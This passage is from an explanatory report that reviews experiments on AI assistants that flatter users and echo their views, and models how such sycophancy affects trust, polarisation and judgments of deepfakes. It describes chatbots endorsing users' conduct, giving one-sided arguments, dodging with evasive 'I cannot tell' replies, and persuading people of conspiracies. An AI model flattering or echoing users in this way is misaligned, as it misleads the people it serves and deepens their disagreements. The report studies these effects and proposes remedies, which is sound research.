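In the models, people trust an assistant more after an expected verdict and less after a surprising one. They either take its agreement at face value or discount it because they suspect sycophancy. Psychologists and economists have tested versions of these assumptions, mostly with everyday claims, quarrels, political opinions and decisions about money.

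### Trusting a source that says what one expected

Peter Collins and colleagues tested the first assumption in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. Participants rated the reliability of a source from 0 to 10, read a claim by that source, and rated the source again. In one example, Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, advised some participants to treat a severe cough with plenty to drink and told others that valium was one of the best remedies. Other participants were told that Michael was a drug addict. In a companion experiment, people rated how convincing a claim was before and after learning who had made it. The researchers ran both experiments twice, with 79 to 131 people each time.

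| Average change on a scale from 0 to 10 | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |
| Belief in a claim from a reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim from an unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |

Trust moved in the predicted direction each time, but the fall of 0.20 is too small to distinguish from no change. The claims in the second run may not have been surprising enough. Before learning the source, people rated the unexpected claims 2.96 on average in the first run and 4.31, near the middle of the scale, in the second. In Olsson's model, a claim with a credence near 0.5 should hardly affect trust. The comparison is rough because people rated how convincing the claims were, which is not the same as their credence in them.

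Trust changed more after unexpected claims in the first run, which does not conflict with Bayes' rule. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, suppose a user's trust in a source is 0.6 and a randomizer would make the claim half the time. If the user's credence in the claim was 0.7, hearing it raises their trust to 0.68. If it was 0.3, hearing the claim lowers their trust to 0.47. The surprising claim changes trust more because a reliable source would seldom make a claim the user thinks is unlikely.

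A further experiment tested whether this change in trust carries over to the next claim, as it did between clips in our examples. Its 416 participants were never asked about reliability. Some read that Michael had told someone else about a cough remedy, and then that he recommended Fluentem, an invented medicine, for preventing heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the second claim, and found it 0.64 points more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. A third group, which read no first claim, gave ratings in between, but the data were inconclusive about how it differed from the other two.

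Collins and colleagues interpret participants' loss of belief in claims from an unreliable source as evidence that people sometimes treat sources as anti-reliable. But participants first rated each claim without a source, and may have assumed an ordinary, fairly reliable one. Learning that the claim came from a drug addict would then remove that support and lower their belief, even if they thought the addict's statements were unrelated to the truth.

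### An AI that takes the user's side

The sources in those experiments were people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how 2,405 Americans responded to advice about personal conflicts. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom users of a Reddit forum had voted to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o.

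| Difference between the defending and the critical reply, on a scale from 1 to 7 | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In the first and third experiments, participants also trusted the AI 6% to 9% more when it defended them, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. This agrees with the source-reliability models, in which agreement carries weight only because it was expected. But the experiments can't show that expectation was the cause, because people in a quarrel usually both expect and want to be told they were right.

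Someone who asks an assistant whether a clip is real may expect one answer and want another. A voter might suspect that an embarrassing video of their candidate is real but hope that it is fake. An assistant that echoes beliefs would call it real, and one that echoes wishes would call it fake. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that political distortion matters most when people's preferences and prior beliefs diverge.

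The second experiment also tested whether people discount advice from an AI. All the replies came from AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants trusted the supposed human more, rating its competence about 0.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 7. Yet the sycophantic reply changed their view of the dispute by about as much under either label. In the models, less trust should mean less influence, although the effect of such a small difference in trust might be too small to detect. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, which fits the models better.

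These experiments compare sycophantic advice with critical advice and include no neutral version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title gives the instructions for the live chat, in which one version of the assistant treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The first version was realistic because it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, but few people use an assistant that always condemns them. Participants rated how right they were only after the chat, so the difference of 1.04 points could mean that the sycophantic version made people surer of themselves, that the critical version made them less sure, or both. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

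### Stronger political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. After short conversations with chatbots that validated their views, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect.

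If supporters and opponents of a policy each talk to a validating chatbot, their opinions will move in opposite directions. This looks like the belief polarization in our example of a fully sycophantic assistant, except that a political opinion isn't a credence in a factual claim. The chatbots' one-sided facts made opinions more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Chandra and colleagues found a similar risk in simulations of an assistant that chooses which true facts to mention.

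But according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, the same research found no effect from standard models. Attitudes changed only with some of the versions instructed to agree or disagree. The experiments therefore show that a more one-sided assistant could change political opinions, but give little reason to think that ordinary ones were already doing so.

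### Advice that brings choices closer together

The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann included a condition with no advice, besides the ordinary and the more sycophantic chatbot described earlier. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either chatted with one of the chatbots or went straight to the decision. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and the suggested opening message stated the participant's leaning.

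Sixty-two percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. The table shows the average gap, in standard deviations, between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. We calculated the gaps after each chat from the reported effects.

| Before the final choice | Gap between the two sides |
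|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, while the more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. An earlier version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* called the narrowing "depolarization", but in this report's terms it is convergence.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap at least somewhat reliably in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened it in one. Of 249 experts in a separate survey, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive choices further apart.

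People seem to have converged because the chatbot gave them information. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when it raised a larger share of opposing arguments or more objective facts. Flattery predicted the outcome less well than the balance of arguments did. These last two findings are correlations, because the researchers did not control what the chatbot said in each conversation.

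### How sycophancy can divide people while advice unites them

These studies seem to conflict partly because they use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Cheng and Reshidi cite a survey in which experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem but disagreed about which behaviours count. Cheng and colleagues studied approval of a person's actions, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured whether a chatbot gave more arguments for one side.

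The choice of comparison matters more. Of Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots, the more sycophantic one left people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart, which agrees with the other studies that sycophancy pushes people apart. Their results differ because the comparison with the group that had no chat shows that something in the advice also brought people together.

Whether that is enough depends on how far the assistant's own view is from the user's. In our example, the assistant's own estimate is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but it shifts its answer by a fixed amount towards each user's side. The users are naive and move halfway from their own estimate to the answer they receive. One pair of users starts at 30 and 70, and another at 45 and 55.

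| Advice | Answers to the two users | Gap for users at 30 and 70 | Gap for users at 45 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 | 10 |
| No slant | 50 and 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Slant of 10 | 40 and 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Slant of 20 | 30 and 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Slant of 30 | 20 and 80 | 50 | 35 |

With a slant of 10, the first pair ends up closer together than without advice but further apart than with honest advice, so a study needs both comparisons to show the full effect. The same assistant drives the second pair apart, because its answers of 40 and 60 are more extreme than those users' original views. Users learn enough from the assistant to outweigh the flattery when their views are far from its own, but they get mostly flattery when they already nearly agree with it.

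Cheng and colleagues instructed their chatbots to approve or condemn whatever the user had done, so the chatbots gave no independent judgment for people to move towards. The ordinary chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* could still offer counterarguments and facts, which made up for its slant.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may also expect sycophancy and correct for it. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, perhaps because they had learned from experience to correct for it. But they could also have converged more because they trust AI more or ask better questions. Convergence alone doesn't show that anyone corrected for sycophancy, since the naive users in our table also converge when the slant is small.

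### Do people notice flattery, and does it matter?

Users can discount sycophancy only if they notice it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 Americans each discussed driverless cars with one of four chatbots running on GPT-4o. Two asked for the user's opinion and then argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. One chatbot of each kind praised the user, and the other used a neutral tone.

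The participants hardly noticed the difference between agreeing and balanced chatbots. On a seven-point scale of how much the chatbot seemed to adapt to their views, they gave the agreeing ones 4.58 and the balanced ones 4.01. But the combination of agreement and praise affected how sincere the chatbot seemed. Sun and Wang call this sincerity "authenticity", which is a different sense of the word from the authenticity of a photo.

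| Tone | Sincerity of the agreeing chatbot (1 to 7) | Sincerity of the balanced chatbot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made a chatbot seem less sincere if it also praised them, but more sincere if it was otherwise neutral, and people trusted the chatbots that seemed more sincere. The praise seems to have made people suspect that the chatbot was trying to please them. A company could therefore make users more trusting by removing the compliments from its assistant while leaving its verdicts sycophantic.

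Twenty-six participants who had talked to the chatbot that agreed with and praised them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Others approved of the agreement. One user of the neutral version wondered whether it was programmed to agree, but decided it wasn't because "I was making good points". Another thought it was fine for an AI to adjust if the user had valid arguments. That is reasonable, but people are poor judges of whether their own arguments are valid.

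Greater trust did not clearly lead to more extreme opinions. Average attitudes to driverless cars did not change significantly. Among people who began with a positive or negative view, 73% of those who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who talked to the neutral, balanced one. This is weak evidence that the chatbot entrenched anyone's view, because each of the four groups had about 56 people and unchanged opinions counted as reinforcement.

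Other experiments also suggest that people often miss sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people described the chatbot that always approved of them and the one that always condemned them as objective or fair about equally often.

A Bayesian user who is confident in their own view could make the same mistake, because they should expect an unbiased adviser to share it. An informed user would remember that the chatbot knew their view before it answered, but the experiments suggest that many real users are closer to naive users. Participants in Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery experiment likewise became more confident when an AI showed them only examples that fitted their guesses.

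People seem to be more alert to flattery when it involves a factual error. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people in which an assistant agreed with what users appeared to believe, even when it was false. Its users relied on it only 58% of the time across three parts of a task and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. One reason may be that a false statement can conflict with something the user already knows, whereas approval of their conduct in a quarrel is much harder to refute.

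Long use might weaken another safeguard, talking to people who disagree. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect across five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. If talking to other people feels like hard work, two users may be less inclined to compare their chats and discover that they got opposite verdicts on the same clip.

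### From quarrels and opinions to photos

None of these experiments asked people whether a photo or video was authentic. The experiments by Collins and colleagues come fairly close, because they used factual claims that participants could not easily check. Their results support the assumption that people judge a source partly by how plausible its claims are. It is less certain that people would revise their trust in an AI assistant by similar amounts, since they may already have used it hundreds of times or have strong opinions about its owner. The partisan responses to Grok's name show that such opinions can matter.

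The experiment in *Flattering to Deceive* is also fairly close, because authenticity verdicts are right or wrong. But users often never learn whether a verdict was right, so a sycophantic verdict on a clip may escape detection as easily as flattering advice does. The studies of quarrels and political opinions are better evidence of how much people like being agreed with than of how far agreement would change their credence that a clip is real. People have more at stake in a judgment of their own conduct than in most clips, although a clip that embarrasses their political party may matter to them almost as much.

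The convergence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* should carry over best to written claims that fact-checkers have already examined, because a user who leans the wrong way can learn something even from a slanted answer. With a new video, the assistant may know hardly more than the user, so it has less information to offset the flattery. The form of the answer also matters. The ordinary chatbot devoted 38% of its considerations to the other side in a conversation, but an assistant that replies only "Yes, it's fake" gives a suspicious user no counterargument.

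## What would help rational users agree, and agree on the truth?

In the models, users who consult an assistant stay divided or move apart for three main reasons. The assistant may echo their views, they may disagree about how reliable it is, or they may mistake its guesses for evidence. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

### Hiding the user's opinion

An assistant can't echo a user's opinion if it has no access to it. In our earlier example of an assistant that echoed naive users half the time, removing the echoes would cut the average gap between those users' beliefs from 0.66 to 0.44, but would not change how much they trusted the assistant to begin with.

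In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether AI assistants are less sycophantic when users ask questions instead of making claims. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 debatable questions about health, relationships and hobbies, and the same content as statements. Sycophancy was almost absent from answers to the questions and 24 percentage points higher in answers to the statements.

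The researchers then tried to make the answers to statements less sycophantic. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped, and having it rephrase the statement as a question before answering helped more. The best method used two models, one to turn the statement into a question and another to answer that question without seeing the original.

Phrasing a prompt as a question is not enough to prevent sycophancy if the user's opinion is still visible. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about choices such as what to name a cat. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" drew 24 points more agreement than the question alone, and agreement rose in 105 of the models. Many newer models agreed less when a user added "right?" to a statement, but nearly all agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". A hesitant user may therefore get more flattery than a confident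 one. Dubois and colleagues found instead that sycophancy rose with the user's certainty, so leaving the opinion out is a more dependable remedy than choosing a particular tone.

Some people already do this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who asks open questions "without any hint of preferred response". None of these studies concerned photos or videos, but the method should work for them too, because a model can't echo an opinion the user hasn't revealed.

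Hiding everything the user says would also hide useful evidence, such as a local resident's knowledge of an airport. The user can include the fact and leave out the conclusion. Developers can also train models to treat facts and conclusions differently. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded models separately for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the evidence they received. This reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points, although the training had not included the kind of pressure that produces it.

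### Publishing error rates

Published error rates would give users a common likelihood ratio. In an earlier example, two users without one both started at 0.50, and the same conflicting verdicts moved one to 0.27 and the other to 0.73.

Suppose instead that both users know the assistants' records. Assistant A labels 95% of genuine clips and 77.5% of fakes "real", while B labels 10% of genuine clips and 60% of fakes "fake". If their errors are independent, "real" from A and "fake" from B give a combined likelihood ratio, genuine to fake, of (0.95/0.775) × (0.10/0.60) = 0.20. Both users would lower their probability that the clip is genuine from 0.50 to 0.17.

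This calculation needs separate accuracy rates for genuine and fake items, not a single accuracy figure. The rates must also come from tests of the assistant's current version on similar items. Rates measured with neutral questions would not apply to a user who gives an opinion first.

Both users must also trust whoever did the checking.

### Telling users what turned out to be true

An assistant could notify users when a fact-checker settles a question the assistant has answered. Two users who see enough of the same outcomes should come to trust the assistant about equally, as in the earlier example of checked verdicts.

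It matters which outcomes users hear about, however. Fact-checkers mostly investigate suspicious items, so users might hear mainly about fakes. Suppose 80% of the clips people ask about are genuine, and assistant A is right about 80.5% of all clips but only 22.5% of the fakes. Users who hear only about the fakes, and mistake them for a fair sample, would conclude that A is usually wrong and start to treat its "real" verdicts as evidence of a fake. The notifications should therefore include genuine items, and users should keep separate tallies for genuine and fake items.

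A correction may also fail to undo the effect of a fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched deepfakes, including one of a person apparently confessing to a crime. The videos could still influence viewers who had been warned that the footage was fake. Later feedback might therefore teach users how reliable an assistant is without fully correcting their beliefs about the event a fake depicts.

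### Saying "I cannot tell"

If an assistant is equally likely to refuse to judge genuine and fake clips, its refusal should not change users' credences. The refusal doesn't bring a believer and a sceptic together, but it doesn't give either of them false confidence.

The cost depends on what they do next. In our example, an assistant has no information about a difficult clip. If it echoes each user half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, naive users who give its verdicts a ratio of 4 end up with an average gap of 0.66. If it says "I cannot tell", the gap stays at 0.60 unless they ask someone else. Suppose a share *s* of users turn to an assistant that always echoes them. The average gap is then

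$$0.60 + 0.28s$$

Saying "I cannot tell" therefore leaves users less divided as long as fewer than about 22% of them switch to the flatterer.

Users may have a reason to switch assistants. In an earlier example, ten agreements raised a naive user's trust in a flattering assistant from 0.60 to 0.99. Ten refusals would leave trust at 0.60 if reliable and unreliable assistants refused equally often. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to reuse an AI that took their side, but *User Detection and Response Patterns* describes people who left ChatGPT because it was too sycophantic. Neither study measured how people respond to an honest "I cannot tell".

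Refusing to judge can also be a form of flattery, and it is harmless only when the refusal depends on the clip and not on the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes evasive sycophancy, in which models restated a user's opinion, offered sympathy or changed the subject without taking a position. If an assistant is right 80% of the time but says "I cannot tell" whenever its verdict would contradict the user, its refusal should have the same ratio of 4 as the verdict it withheld. A naive sceptic would give the refusal a ratio of 1 and stay at 0.20 instead of moving to 0.50.

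### Comparing answers

Two users can check for flattery without knowing whether the clip is real. In the earlier example, a fully sycophantic assistant moved the believer to 0.94 and the sceptic to 0.06 by giving them opposite verdicts, and both trusted it more afterwards.

Now they show each other their answers. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, this has the same effect as one user getting both verdicts. Both users conclude that the assistant is a randomizer, so their trust in it falls to zero and their credences return to 0.80 and 0.20.

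The comparison reduces the gap from 0.88 to 0.60, which removes the disagreement the assistant added but not the disagreement the users started with. It also means the users will never believe the assistant again, which is too harsh if it merely made a mistake.

Olsson's model is less strict, because a good source can sometimes be wrong. With the trust distribution used earlier, the accuracy the two users expect falls from 0.82 to 0.71 when they compare answers. Their credences still return to 0.80 and 0.20, because getting one right answer and one wrong answer is equally probable whichever answer is right. But a later verdict on another clip can inform both of them.

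Neither model includes flattery as an explanation. Suppose the users think there is a 10% chance that the assistant always echoes people, and that otherwise it is right 80% of the time and judges afresh for each user. An echoing assistant would certainly tell both of them what they already thought. An impartial one would do so with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The comparison therefore raises the probability of an echo to

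$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.16} = 0.41$$

If the same thing happens with three clips, the probability reaches 0.96. A user who looked only at their own chat would raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.14 after one agreement, because an impartial assistant would often agree too. Comparing chats with someone who disagrees is a much better test for flattery than rereading one's own.

### One note for everyone

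A public note avoids private, conflicting verdicts because everyone sees the same text. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested whether AI could write community notes on X that people with different politics would accept. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. The system wrote none for 6.9% of the posts because it had too little evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, each labelled as AI-written. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, but only 814 posts received both an AI note and a human one.

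X doesn't choose notes by majority vote. Its bridging rule looks for notes that people find helpful even if they usually disagree with each other. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts each rating as

$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_{\text{rater}} + i_{\text{note}} + f_{\text{rater}} \times f_{\text{note}}$$

Here μ is the overall average and *i*_rater reflects how generous a rater is. The last term captures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, which on X roughly follows the divide between left and right. The remaining term, *i*_note, is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note publicly if this score is high enough. The score rises if both sides like the note but stays low if only the left does, because the viewpoint term then accounts for most of the good ratings.

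The study used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown publicly as helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Judged unhelpful by the algorithm | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Helpfulness score, using only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, but these shares are not a fair comparison of quality. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher.

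The political results are more mixed than the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. From the study's estimates, we calculate an advantage of about 0.10 among left-leaning raters too, but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. This is still encouraging for a common source, because right-leaning raters did not reject the AI notes. In Hegemann's experiment, by contrast, AI labels reduced Republicans' engagement with misleading posts more than fact-checkers' labels did.

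The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker point out that it had no reverse image search or watermark detector, and that the model writing the notes received only still images from videos. The test is therefore better evidence for AI notes on written claims than for AI judgments about whether a clip is authentic.

It also measured whether people found notes helpful, not whether the notes were true or changed anyone's beliefs. Among people who were at least partly critical of a note, similar shares marked AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%) as incorrect. The bridging rule can reject a true note that one side dislikes, or accept a false one that both sides find plausible.

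### When everyone agrees on the same mistake

People can agree because they all overestimate the same assistant. Assistant A misses 77.5% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. Suppose it calls a fake clip real. The table shows our calculation for two users who know these error rates and two who think the assistant is right 90% of the time.

| What both users believe about the assistant | Believer, from 0.80 | Sceptic, from 0.20 | Gap |
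|---|---|---|---|
| Its true error rates | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The two users who overestimate the assistant's accuracy agree much more, but both now think the fake is probably real. Someone who judged the assistant only by how much it reduced disagreement would prefer this outcome. Publishing the assistant's error rates would make both users more accurate here, but they would disagree more.

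Relying on one assistant also makes its mistakes harder to discover. If everyone uses A, it flags only 22.5% of fakes. If people use four assistants with the same miss rate and unrelated errors, at least one would flag 64% of them. The resulting disagreements between users could prompt someone to investigate. Real assistants share some of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

Li and Bakker raise a related concern about community notes, where a few operators now produce a substantial share. They cite a May 2026 report by Indicator; according to its headline, eight AI bots write half of the notes. They want researchers to study how this affects the diversity of fact-checking and whether people keep contributing. A trusted assistant could also actively spread falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments that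 measured people's belief in a conspiracy theory before and after they talked to an AI.

Other researchers stress the harm of having no common reference point. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) argue that in a polarized environment without credible, shared signals, people may stop trying to be accurate and instead reason as partisans. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) warn that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, those whose opinions are most prominent gain power.

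These positions are easier to reconcile if users share a way of checking verdicts rather than a single assistant. They could consult different assistants but accept the same published error rates, provenance marks and corrections. They would disagree more often at first than if they all trusted one assistant, but they would have a way to find out who was wrong.

### Dismissing genuine evidence

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a genuine recording as a fake. This helps people who deny what they really did, an advantage that Chesney and Citron call the "liar's dividend". They argue that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because denials become more plausible.

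Schiff and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, who then falsely called the story misinformation, responded in another way or said nothing. When the scandal was reported in writing, the false claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In one experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The effect appeared even among supporters of the other party.

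Calling a video a deepfake raised support for a politician in only one of four comparisons, in November 2022, when the politician also blamed opponents. But *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a later experiment in which falsely calling a real video a deepfake did help. In that experiment, 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

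| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After the apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| How manipulated the video seemed, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| How manipulated the video seemed, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Part of the difference in leadership ratings may come from the apology, which admitted the offence. The experiment had no group that read no response, so it can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. The other ratings are more worrying because a 4 meant "undecided", so people were on average unsure about the first politician's genuine video even after the apology.

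A denial alone should not change a Bayesian's mind much, because guilty politicians have a reason to deny too. Suppose innocent politicians always call a damaging video fake and guilty ones do so 80% of the time. The denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in favour of "fake". A supporter who gave the video a 0.30 chance of being fake before the denial should then give it only 0.35.

An assistant can make the lie much more effective. If it echoes the supporter and they naively give its "fake" verdict a likelihood ratio of 4, their probability that the video is fake rises to 0.68. If they had started at 0.05 because they thought such fakes were rare, the same denial and verdict would have raised it to only 0.21. This fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that such lies would work better as people came to expect fakes. An impartial assistant that was right 80% of the time and called the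 video real would lower the first supporter's probability to 0.12.

Real people may also judge a denial by who makes it. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said footage was AI-generated. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), some commenters cited his bad reputation, and others thought he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. Both are reasonable evidence, but they depend on what people already think of the politician. Poliscidata's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, a summary of two randomized experiments, reports that partisan bias affected judgments of genuine political videos more than judgments of fabricated ones.

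Fact-checking may help. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues added a fact check that rejected the politician's denial, and the small gain in support disappeared. General warnings about deepfakes could have the opposite effect if they make people doubt every video. Making assistants flag more clips has a similar drawback. They would catch more fakes but would usually flag more genuine recordings too, and liars could cite those false alarms.
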